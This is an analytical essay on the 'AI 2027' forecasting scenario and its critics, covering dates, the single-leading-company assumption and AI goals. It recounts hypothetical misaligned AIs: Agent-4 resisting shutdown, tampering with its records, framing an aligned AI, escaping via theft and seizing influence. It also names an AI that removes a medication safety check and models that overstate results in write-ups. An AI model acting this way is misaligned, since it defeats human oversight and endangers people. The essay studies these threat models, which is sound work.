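Forecasters with a computer model can do better by simulating thousands of possible histories and basing the story on one complete history near the middle. The story's dates would at least be consistent with each other. AI Futures Project notes that setting every input to its median sometimes produces a date very different from the median of the simulated histories, so that shortcut is not reliable.

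### Quiet months and eventful years

Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the story was the team's best guess "at each moment" about what would most likely happen next. If the team had followed that method strictly, the story would have left out almost every major shock.

If the chance of such a shock is 3 per cent a month, as in Lifland's example, the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63 per cent (1 − 0.97³³).

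The quiet version of those 33 months, with no shocks, has a 37 per cent chance of coming true. A version with a shock only in one particular month, such as May 2026, has a chance of about 1.1 per cent. The quiet version is therefore 32 times as likely as that one, and a writer looking for the most probable story would be right to choose it. But it still has a 63 per cent chance of being wrong, because there are 33 versions with one shock and many more with two or more.

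Harms called the scenario "unrealistically smooth". He listed things that could happen instead, such as tariffs on AI chips, a war, a major terrorist attack or the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. He argued that anyone who plans a building project by imagining the most plausible next step will fall for the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things take.

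He also links the lack of shocks to the early date, because he thinks shocks can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. A breakthrough in hardware might bring AGI forward, but strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation could delay it by much more. As an invented example, suppose there is a 3 per cent chance of a shock every month, and each shock delays AI by six months on average. By the end of 2027, the average history would be about six months behind the story without shocks.

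Harms was not hostile to the forecast, and his own most likely date for humans losing control of the Earth was 2028. He said the authors knew their story was too smooth, but he wished they had warned readers of this more visibly. He predicted people would later call the story too fast because it had left out some unlikely event that happened anyway.

Alexander defended the smoothness when he spoke to Patel. He said the team was trying to take an almost conservative position, in which trends continue and "nobody does an insane thing". He thought it was a mistake to treat a future in which nothing happens as the default, because that would require AI progress to stop suddenly, and somebody would have to explain why.

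That is a good defence of the chapters up to the end of 2026, which mostly extend measured trends. Those trends continued through a pandemic, a chip shortage and American export controls, so they already reflect a fair amount of disruption. The defence is weaker for the chapters on 2027, because they no longer rely on straight-line extrapolation and because the shocks that would matter most, such as a government shutting down the leading AI project, have not happened before.

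Lifland conceded that the team should perhaps have "sampled more crazy things". Sampling here means drawing events at random according to their probabilities instead of always picking the likeliest option, so an event with a 3 per cent chance each month turns up in about 3 months out of every 100. Lifland also said that this would have given critics of the scenario more to criticise.

Suppose the story had included an earthquake in Taiwan in May 2026 as an example of the kind of shock that would probably happen at some point. Critics would have taken it as a prediction of that earthquake and, after May, as a failed one. The earthquake would also have made the story less convincing, because nothing in the plot would have caused it. A story with a realistic number of shocks could therefore look like a worse forecast even if it gave a better idea of the period.

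### How the forecasts moved away from 2027 and back

For nine months after publication, the authors' medians moved later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the models released with the story, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had been running at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. The authors' most likely years moved less than their medians. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that his and Kokotajlo's were still around 2028 or 2029.

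The forecasts then began to shorten. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Much of the evidence came from METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5. He was also so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he cut the task length he thought AI would have to reach to replace programmers from three years of human work to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again.

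The biggest change came in November. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), this implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put real progress five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 per cent.

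Everyone who wrote the update now thought that AI would probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only a 50 per cent chance before 2029. The group also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. It also relies heavily on one report, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain mistakes, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

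*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people outside the group also reconsidered their forecasts after METR's report, while many others remained sceptical. Later that month, Patel (2026) recorded a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent. Erdil put it at about 20 per cent, and his median forecast for full automation was 2040.

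By then, the group's next story was out of date too, this time in the other direction. *AI 2040: Plan A* was published in July 2026. When announcing it, AI Futures Project explained that superintelligence would have arrived in the story in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't stepped in. Four months later, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. He and his colleagues can update their forecasting page whenever they change their minds, but the dates in a published story don't change.

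### What a correct date would prove

When the story was published, 2027 was no longer the median forecast of its lead author, Kokotajlo, and the authors had kept the date partly to save themselves work, which has nothing to do with when AGI will arrive. If AI does take over AI research in 2027, many people will say that the story was right, but the correct date would mostly count in favour of Kokotajlo's judgement in January 2024, when 2027 was still his median, and of the team's later view that it was the most likely year.

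It is fairer to judge the authors by the probabilities they gave. Suppose that in April 2025 one forecaster gave a 20 per cent chance of events moving as fast as in the story, as Alexander did, and a sceptic gave 2 per cent. If events do move that fast, that is strong evidence for the first forecaster's view, which made the outcome ten times as likely as the sceptic's did. If they don't, that is only weak evidence for the sceptic's view, because the first forecaster gave that outcome an 80 per cent chance and the sceptic gave it 98. These comparisons would be the same whatever year was in the title.

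The reason for an early arrival would matter too. The authors argued that AI would speed up its own development, and METR's estimate supports that argument more directly than it supports any particular date. But their record on this point is mixed. Lifland told AXRP that their original model contained an error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research. The corrected model gave very little chance to the acceleration that METR estimated, while the story was only five months behind. The judgement behind the story may have been better than either model, or it may have been lucky, and an intelligence explosion in 2027 would not show which.

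The year in the title could also be wrong even if the forecast behind it was good. If AGI arrives in 2028, people will say *AI 2027* was off by a year, although 2028 was Kokotajlo's median when he published it.

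## Why do these stories have one leading company and one AI with a clear purpose?

A story about the race to build superintelligence needs a character for the reader to follow, and choosing one means making a forecast. A writer who puts one company well ahead of the rest is predicting that the race will have a clear leader, and one who gives an AI a motive is predicting what its training will make it want. Readers can easily miss these predictions because they look like part of the setting.

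In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months. *AI 2027* says it uses a fictional company to avoid singling out a real one. That doesn't explain why one company is ahead, since the team could have invented three companies as easily as one.

### How OpenBrain got its lead

Lifland told AXRP that, as far as he could remember, OpenAI was probably ahead when he began the draft in early 2024. The team assumed by default that the future would look similar. As publication approached, the race seemed to be tightening, and they began to think several companies might end up close together. They kept the single leader anyway, because a big change has "ripple effects throughout the whole scenario". They had kept the year 2027 for much the same reason.

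Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely and the team could probably have foreseen it. He thinks OpenAI had led mostly because it was the first to use so much computing power, so if the team had guessed that computing power would not stay concentrated, they should also have guessed that the race would be close. A close race would also fit the story's own figures. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, and the other American companies together have about 50 per cent, enough for two rivals of OpenBrain's size.

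The team's tabletop exercises kept the companies separate, so the people who knew the subject best were used to thinking about several competitors. When they wrote the story, they reduced those competitors to one leader.

### What depends on having one leader

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can keep its best models secret because nobody is close behind. In January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2. According to a note, about 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials, some of whom are spies, know what the model can do. The models that trailing American companies release in July only approach what OpenBrain had in January. The leak in October causes an uproar partly because the public has never heard of Agent-4.

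In a close race, a company that held back its best model would lose customers to a rival that released its own. Lifland expects close competition to narrow the gap between internal and public models. Harms, in his commentary for MIRI, argues that companies have to release models to attract staff and investors, and he expected something like Agent-2 to be on the market by May 2027. People who had used such a model for months might still find the leaked memo alarming, but they would already know roughly what AI could do.

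The committee's vote also matters because of OpenBrain's lead. No other American company has anything like its AI, and the committee worries only about a Chinese competitor, so ten people can decide whether the world's most advanced AI keeps running. If two American rivals were a month behind, a vote to stop would put one of them in the lead. The committee would then need power over the whole industry to determine the outcome.

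In the slowdown ending, the government gives OpenBrain even more of the industry. In a passage quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the top five trailing companies, and most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain. The response also complains that the story invites readers to take it as one about OpenAI. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that if AI is successfully aligned, power will by default pass to a few dozen technology oligarchs and members of the executive branch. He thought it fair to call their rule "technofeudalism".

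Lifland thinks a close race would make this concentration of power at least a little less likely, since several companies could check each other. But he also thinks the government might choose a favourite. If officials used one company's AIs for everything and did what its chief executive wanted, that company could probably crush competitors whose technology was almost as good.

The number of companies affects what a hostile AI would do. Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain and works to make its successor loyal to itself, rather than trying to escape. Lifland explains that the leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so an escaped AI would have little computing power and would soon fall behind. An AI that stays may end up making the company's decisions and then the government's. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that staying would gain an AI less if three companies were equally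 advanced, because controlling one of them might bring only a third of the influence. Lifland replied that escaping would also become less attractive, since the other companies' AIs could help find the escaped AI. He was not sure which effect would be stronger.

### How likely is a clear leader?

Harms called it "very wrong" to assume a front-runner with competitors three or more months behind. He argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ in important ways and were mostly close enough to catch up with each other. He objected much less to merging the Chinese companies, because he thought China's government was more likely to centralise their work.

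Harms also gave a reason to expect the race to stay close, which he called slipstream effects. Researchers change companies and take what they know with them. They also talk at parties and publish results, and some companies spy on others. Each of these helps the followers more than the leader. He noted that OpenAI had once been clearly in front and had already lost that position.

The team's reply was partly a concession. They had come to see the race as closer than they had realised, but they still considered a single leader a reasonable guess. Even if the companies were level for now because OpenAI had faltered, regression to the mean would probably give one of them a lead of a couple of months again within a few years. (Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more ordinary ones.)

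That argument works only if one company usually leads by a few months and ties are the exception, and the industry is too young for anyone to know whether that is true. Lifland's own explanation of OpenAI's early lead also weakens the argument. If the lead came from a head start in computing power that rivals have since matched, there is no particular reason to expect another.

A better argument for the team's position is that small leads could matter far more once AI speeds up research. In the story, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more chips) is 50 times as fast in September 2027 as it would be without AI. At that speed, one month produces about four years' worth of ordinary progress, so a rival just one month behind on the same path would have far less capable AIs. Lifland suggests that the leader could use this advantage to buy chips from companies whose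 AIs make worse use of them, or to lobby the government to protect its position.

So companies could be nearly tied before the takeoff, and one could still dominate during it. But in the story, OpenBrain also dominates earlier. In late 2026, just as other companies seem to be catching up, it releases a cheap model called Agent-1-mini that "blows the competition out of the water again". In the real world, the best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close to each other in late 2026, and no company had a lead like OpenBrain's.

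Harms was right on this point and the story was wrong. The evidence is less decisive about unreleased models, because a company with a secret lead of several months would look much like its rivals from outside. The evidence also doesn't show what would happen in a takeoff. Harms himself thought it reasonable to imagine the White House pushing the companies to work together in the autumn of 2027 if reports suggested that China was ahead.

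### A version with three American companies

Steven Veld wrote the most direct test of the single-leader assumption in a training programme for AI safety researchers, and AI Futures Project published it in early 2026. In his scenario, OpenBrain leads two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by only one month. Veld kept the year 2027 so that a change of date would not affect the comparison.

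Competition pushes the companies to sell powerful models early. In mid-2027 a hospital network has NeuroMorph's AI update the software that dispenses its medication. To make the program faster, the AI removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four patients die. Protests follow, Congress passes a law on testing, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4 to 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent at OpenBrain. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October, the public and the government already have a reason to take it seriously.

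Elaris's AI, Elara-3, is mostly aligned, while Agent-4 is hostile, as in the original. The government has the two AIs test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts can't be certain. This couldn't happen in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has no equally advanced AI from another company to compare with its own.

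The number of companies in a story can change which outcome is most likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each company builds one AI, which has a 40 per cent chance of being aligned. With one company, the country gets either an aligned AI or a misaligned one. With three companies whose results are independent, the chance that at least one AI is aligned is 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³), and the chance that at least one is misaligned is 94 per cent (1 − 0.4³). The most likely outcome, at 72 per cent, is that the country has both kinds at once, which a story with one company leaves out.

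Real companies' results would be correlated, because they use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers. If their AIs always turned out alike, the chance of a mixture would fall to zero. Lifland said he was very uncertain how closely the results would match.

Veld is also unsure whether a mixture of aligned and misaligned AIs would be safer. An aligned AI can tell the truth about itself and has people on its side, but a misaligned one can break laws and act without permission, and can exploit any field where attack is easier than defence.

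In the scenario, Agent-4 escapes by letting Chinese hackers steal it, joins forces with China's AI, and later offers itself to governments that distrust the United States. More than a dozen countries begin to use it. After a drone attack and threats of nuclear war, the three AIs agree that the two hostile ones will get three-quarters of the universe and leave Earth alone. All three then build a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement.

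By then, most of the large cast is gone. Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph in October, and in November the president has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris. The United States again has one main project, with an oversight committee, and again makes a deal with a hostile AI through Consensus-1, an idea Veld took from *AI 2027*. Veld was surprised to end up so close to the original slowdown ending. He had tried two other endings and run into problems with both, and he says he doesn't know whether the resemblance reflects something real or a lack of imagination.

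Reaching the same ending with a different cast is only weak evidence that the ending doesn't depend much on the cast, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing what happened, so the two stories share much of their authorship. Veld also changed more than the number of companies. In his story, Agent-4 fights back when threatened with shutdown, alignment is slightly easier and the government is somewhat more competent. He admits that he followed the branch in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. The alternative was a world war, with the AIs attempting to take over, and he found it hard to say which was more likely.

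Kokotajlo commented that the scenario's upheaval and treaty were a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

### Giving the AI a motive

The AI in a story needs a motive, just as a human character does, because readers can't follow scheming like Agent-4's unless they know what the AI wants. A forecaster who assigns probabilities to six possible goals still has to pick one for the character to act on when she writes the story.

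*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the story, sets out those six possibilities for Agent-3, the model before Agent-4. Kokotajlo and two co-authors, Larsen and Lifland, each estimated the chance that each kind of goal would feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Each person's estimates can add up to more than 100 per cent because an AI can have several goals.

| Possible goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
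|---|---|---|---|
| What the company's written rules specify | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting high scores in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that tended to go with high scores, such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The three men disagreed widely about how likely the pursuit of high scores was to matter. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 50%, and Larsen put it at 5%.

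Kokotajlo describes an experiment that shows why an AI's goals are hard to predict. Researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in a virtual maze, and during training the cheese was always near the top right. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the top-right corner. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had earned the same scores in training, so the researchers could not tell from the scores which goal the network had learned.

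For Agent-4, the team chose goals from the fifth row. Knowledge, influence and survival are useful for almost any task, so training might reward an AI for seeking them until it wanted them for their own sake. The team describes the result as a complicated mess of drives, which it sums up as a wish to keep doing AI research, keep growing in knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Lifland's 10 or 20 per cent for these specific goals is consistent with the 50 and 80 per cent in the table, which are for Agent-3 and cover any case in which such goals are prominent, even alongside others.

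A good defence of this choice is that an AI with almost any other long-term aim would also find power and survival useful, so it might behave much as Agent-4 does for most of the story. If so, the story's events are more likely than the particular motive it gives Agent-4.

But some of the other goals would produce a different plot. Kokotajlo points out that an AI obsessed with high scores should be fairly easy to expose. A capable safety team could offer it a high score for plainly breaking the rules and see whether it did so. Such an AI could still be dangerous, but it would be bad at conspiring in secret. An AI that cared about power but also a little about people might take over and then treat them quite differently than Agent-4 would, since Agent-4 is described in the text as having almost no concern for human preferences.

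Inconsistency may be the most important thing these stories leave out. All three men thought it at least 80 per cent likely that Agent-3 would pursue different goals in different circumstances. Kokotajlo compares this to someone who thinks of himself as an altruist but attends only to his career, until he passes a drowning child and risks a great deal to save it. Such an AI might follow its rules when they were perfectly clear and ignore them otherwise. A novelist can make one such change believable, but readers would see an AI that changed its aims from scene to scene as bad writing. The story has a villain with a consistent purpose by the time Agent-4 appears.

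Harms thought that "likes to succeed", one of Agent-4's traits, was a plausible goal, but that early AGIs would more likely have a "messy hodgepodge" of desires, as people do.

AI 2027 treats Agent-4 as one character who thinks and plans, although OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of it by September 2027. It justifies this in a note, arguing that the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation. Harms instead imagined groups of AIs inside a company trying to corrupt each other and starting rebellions that spread. That would slow research down and give the reader no single opponent to follow.

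The team put less work into whether the AI would be hostile than into when it would arrive. When Filan asked how they had settled how well alignment would go, Lifland described sessions at a whiteboard and said he didn't have a very satisfying answer. The AI was misaligned probably because that was the team's median view when they started, and such views are hard to change. They had models for timelines and takeoff, but the closest thing they had for alignment was the list of goals. Readers who see careful charts beside the story could easily assume that the AI's hostility was modelled just as carefully.

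### Writing a mind cleverer than the author

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, ran into another difficulty in the 1960s. He had published a story about a chimpanzee with computer-enhanced intelligence and wanted to write about the first human with the same enhancement. When he tried something similar, John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

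Campbell objected that an author can't invent the plans of someone much cleverer than the author. A writer can spend a month on a decision that the character makes in a second, and can arrange for the character's guesses to be right, but a human still has to think of every plan in the story.

*AI 2027* acknowledges this just before its two endings, comparing its task to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. It goes ahead anyway, on the view that much of the value would be lost if it simply asserted that the AI would find some way to win. It also reports that having to be concrete led to a better understanding of the strategic situation.

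It also produced at least one implausible scene. In his comments on Veld's scenario, Kokotajlo admits that in the slowdown ending Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thinks a real AI that capable would probably find some way to resist. The writers had to let a committee defeat a superhuman strategist because the slowdown ending depends on Agent-4 being removed.

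Someone who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still confidently predict that the grandmaster will beat a beginner. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares base their case on this distinction between outcomes, which are sometimes easy to predict, and the routes to them, which usually aren't. The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes the control of Galvanic, the fictional company that made it, and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one illustration of how this could happen. They don't expect events to follow it, and they think a real superintelligence would probably use methods they couldn't foresee.

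The Sable story is a more cautious use of fiction than *AI 2027*, which was meant to get the sequence of events itself as accurate as possible. The argument in the rest of the book doesn't depend on any detail about Sable being right, so the story adds no evidence for that argument, although it may make readers more confident in it. The story also has the familiar cast of one company and one AI with a clear goal.

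Predicting the winner at chess is easy because everyone knows the grandmaster is trying to win, but people disagree about what a superintelligence would want. A forecaster who is sure that an AI will be far more capable than people and will want something incompatible with human survival can predict the result without knowing the steps that lead to it. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland were much less sure what their AI would want, so the chess comparison can support only a conditional forecast from them, about what would happen if an AI had goals like Agent-4's.

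## Why are AI forecasts so often told from inside a laboratory?

Telling a forecast from inside a laboratory can turn a storytelling technique into a claim about causes. The narrator gives reasons for what happens in the laboratory but reports events elsewhere without explaining them. Readers may come to assume that the people in the laboratory decide the future, and so may authors who have spent a year with those people.

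*AI 2027* takes place mostly inside OpenBrain, with regular scenes at the White House and a few among China's leaders.

### Who acts and who reacts

A note in *AI 2027* lists the 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 government officials who know in January 2027 what Agent-2 can do. At OpenBrain, 140 of them work on making the models more capable and 10 on alignment. Of the officials, 15 work in the White House, 30 for the defence and energy departments and the cybersecurity agency, and 5 for the AI Safety Institute. Nobody on the list is from Congress, the courts, or a department responsible for jobs, health or schools. People on the list make most of the American decisions in the chapters that follow, because hardly anyone else knows there are decisions to make.

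The story describes the executive branch as "basically the only actor that can stop them", and another note explains that Congress and the courts can't because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and "too out of the loop". A political scientist could look for evidence on whether they are slow or deferential. But Congress is out of the loop only because OpenBrain keeps its best model secret, which it can do because it has such a big lead. If OpenBrain had put Agent-2 on sale, members of Congress could have tried it themselves.

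After the memo leaks in October, legislators send subpoenas, and many say that stopping AI is their top priority. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in, but the committee of company and government representatives still makes the decision. By December, in the race ending, the most powerful members of Congress are taking advice from Agent-5.

Workers appear mostly as statistics in AI 2027. In 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, and the story includes no result. According to a note, by October 2027 AI is doing a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, while unemployment has risen by only 1 per cent in a year. The only workers who change an outcome are employees of OpenBrain, the company where the narrator is placed. When the White House considers replacing their chief executive, they protest and the White House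 backs off.

The narrator isn't on the company's side, though. When OpenBrain holds back Agent-2, the text puts "dangers" and "responsibly" in sceptical quotation marks. Kokotajlo has said that he and his co-authors meant to show an incompetent government captured by corporate lobbyists, and he was sorry that some readers thought it was competent. Their mistake is understandable, because the story gives the advisers' reasons for leaving OpenBrain alone but little of the opposing case.

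### An earlier view from San Francisco

In June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027* came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI until the company dismissed him that spring. The essays begin, "You can see the future first in San Francisco." He thought perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in that city and in the AI laboratories, understood what was about to happen. He called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and expected automated researchers to then fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

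The two works share a mechanism, a Chinese rival and an approximate date. But Aschenbrenner was writing an argument, so he had to state his premise that people in San Francisco see the future first, and readers can dispute it. People there do see new models first, but whether they also see the future first depends on how much of it those models determine. In a story, the premise can go unstated because the narrator is already there.

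Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and wrote, "Somewhere in a SCIF, the endgame will be on." (A SCIF is a secure room for classified work.) He expected control to move from the laboratories to the government, but a small group would still make the decisions. His recommendations therefore concentrate on protecting the laboratories' secrets and keeping America ahead of China. Someone who expected the outcome to depend on thousands of employers and regulators would have had to recommend something else.

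### Careers, secrets and small rooms

One explanation for the laboratory viewpoint is that some authors used to work in one. *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among its sources, alongside trends and war games, though according to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, only Kokotajlo had that experience. He had been a governance researcher working on scenario planning, which is similar to what he did next.

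The reviewers the team thanks by name include former OpenAI employees such as Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, but also Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, and the economist Anton Korinek. Congressional staff and journalists have joined the team's role-plays, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. However, the role-play starts in the story's April 2027, after an American company has automated coding and China has stolen the model. A congressional aide can therefore change what happens next, but can't question how the laboratory became so important.

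AI Futures Project explains this starting point by saying that major government intervention is unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer. That is a forecast about governments, and it justifies leaving them in the background for the first two years.

Forecasters' past jobs at AI companies can't fully explain the setting, because people who never worked at one choose it too. Yudkowsky and Soares, who come from a non-profit research institute, began their story of Sable inside the company that made it.

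Secrecy is a more general reason. Laboratories know how good their unreleased models are, how those models were trained and how much time they save the laboratories' researchers. Forecasters need this information, so those with contacts in a laboratory have an advantage and will naturally use it. Aschenbrenner said that he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Hospitals, courts and tax offices are much less secretive, but their knowledge about adopting new technology is scattered across thousands of institutions, and none of it makes a forecaster sound well informed. So forecasters may give laboratories more weight simply because news from them is scarce and exciting. They may also learn a lot about one laboratory and generalise from it.

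A laboratory is also easier to write about, because the reader can watch a few people who know each other argue in a room and decide. It is harder to write a scene in which 5,000 hospitals each decide whether to buy a product. Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, noticed this kind of simplification in the story when she discussed it with Jessica in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, an episode of the Reboot podcast. She said that the United States, China, the president, the chief executive and the public each behave like a single person, though she added that she was being a little unfair.

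The setting of a forecast depends on the question its writers ask as well as on craft. Barnett and colleagues wanted to know about harms to the public, so they generated stories about members of the public. In their stories about AI in the news, the main character could be a journalism graduate whose brother is out of work. Stories told from inside a laboratory can overlook the public, whereas these leave out AI's developers. Emily's newsroom already has its AI, and the people who built it don't appear.

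### Is the story a sales pitch?

The critic SE Gyges made a harsher argument about the viewpoint in August 2025. He pointed out that OpenAI had lost about $5 billion in 2024 and was trying to raise $40 billion, which made sense only if its future research would be far more profitable than its current products. In the story, a company much like OpenAI has a comfortable lead, automates its own research and is worth $8 trillion by October 2027. Gyges thought most of the story's shakiest assumptions would be worth at least $100 billion to OpenAI if true, and that he could have read the text aloud to investors as a pitch.

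Gyges theorized, without accusing anyone of lying, that people who spend years at a company absorb its view of the world, because the company has every reason to collect facts that support its plans and few reasons to look for others. Even people who leave in protest can still hold that view.

Several replies are partly convincing. Kokotajlo's record makes him an unlikely salesman. Alexander told Patel that Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left, although he expected this to cost him millions of dollars in stock options. Kokotajlo also had the central idea before he joined the company in 2022. In 2021 he cut a chapter on 2027 from *What 2026 Looks Like*, and that chapter had reached the point where "the automation loop was starting to take off". A commenter who annotated Gyges' essay point by point wrote that the plot would work equally well if OpenBrain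 were some other company, and that the authors say they hope the events won't happen.

Gyges had offered to bet that OpenAI's coding assistants would not make its research 50 per cent faster than its competitors'. The commenter also pointed out that the figure in the story compares OpenBrain with the same company working without AI. Gyges accepted the correction but still thought the gain was too large.

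Motive aside, the story only partly resembles a pitch. An investor would like OpenBrain's lead, its revenue and the helpful president. But OpenBrain also has its most valuable asset stolen by China, has an approval rating of minus 35 per cent, and sells a model that outside testers consider extremely dangerous. It then loses control of its next model, and in one ending almost everyone dies as a result.

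A forecast that matches somebody's financial interest deserves a more careful check. But the match is weak evidence that the forecast is wrong, because if AI really were about to automate AI research, honest forecasters and fund-raisers would both say so. The story does rest on the same belief as a fund-raising pitch, that the future gets decided in the laboratory. Gyges' account of how employees absorb such a belief is plausible, but Kokotajlo's earlier writing suggests that he held it before he took the job.

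### Does predicting the future hide people's choices?

Huang's main objection was that by aiming for accuracy and stressing their forecasting records, the forecasters make the future look inevitable, especially to readers who haven't thought much about AI. This objection would apply even if they had never met anyone from OpenAI. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the story depressing and discouraging. Huang wanted the forecasters to show where people could intervene, and she prefers to think of the future as something people construct rather than predict.

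She also gave an example of choices that the laboratory viewpoint leaves out. She told Jessica that AI spreads through the economy in the story as if this "just happens", whereas real employers don't replace their staff en masse as soon as research shows that a machine is good enough. Each employer has to decide whether to do it, and they can decide differently.

*AI 2027*'s standard reply is that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". It says the same about its hopeful ending, and it does not endorse many of the choices in either branch. This answers people who think its writers want a race with China, but not Huang, who accepted that they hoped to be wrong and asked why they had put that hope in a footnote.

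Kokotajlo replied to her more directly in an online exchange, which she described on the podcast. He said he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he doubted the story would have that much influence. Policy recommendations would come later, he said, and make more sense once people understood where events were heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to having a few powerful people use their influence privately.

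Huang thought that he underrated his influence and should have published the recommendations at the same time. She was soon proved right about his influence, when Vice-President J. D. Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the story. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The group's full recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out fifteen months after the story.

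Kokotajlo's hope for a public conversation also fits awkwardly with the story he and his co-authors wrote, in which the public finds out late, gets angry and has little effect. A reader who believes the story might reasonably conclude that the people worth talking to are the few with influence over events.

Setting forecasts outside the laboratory would not by itself solve Huang's problem. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared texts from three camps: MIRI, which fears extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up; and DAIR, an institute that studies the harm AI already does to marginalised people. They argue that all three camps tend to treat AI's course as already settled, and so narrow the policies that people consider. Some critical scholars, for example, think that AI's harms are too deeply rooted for regulation to help. The analysis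 covers only one text from each camp and can't show what effect the texts had on any government. But none of the three texts comes from a leading AI laboratory, so writing from elsewhere can evidently present AI's course as inevitable too.

### If AI research drives everything else

Apart from careers and craft, AI 2027 has a good reason to be told from inside a laboratory. Alexander told Patel that the scenario concentrates on coding because "coding is what starts the intelligence explosion". AIs that can code help researchers build better AIs, which help even more. Once research is going 10 or 100 times as fast, the abilities that AI still lacks will soon follow. If so, someone watching hospitals in 2027 will see only the consequences of what happened in a laboratory a few months earlier.

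This defence holds only if AI can do AI research, the research speeds up a great deal as a result, and the new AIs change the rest of the world quickly. A narrator in a laboratory is well placed to see whether AI can do the research, but much less able to judge how fast everyone else will respond.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested the first of these in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found, which neither model had been exposed to. Neither succeeded, despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human method gave, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the problem. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results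 are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

Epoch's result suggests that these two models could not yet replace people in inventing new methods. This is consistent with the story, in which AI becomes better than humans at all AI research only in August 2027. A tool can still speed up research a good deal, as Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's November estimate for Anthropic, while people supply the best ideas. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, so a laboratory that learned about its own progress from such reports would think it was further ahead than it was.

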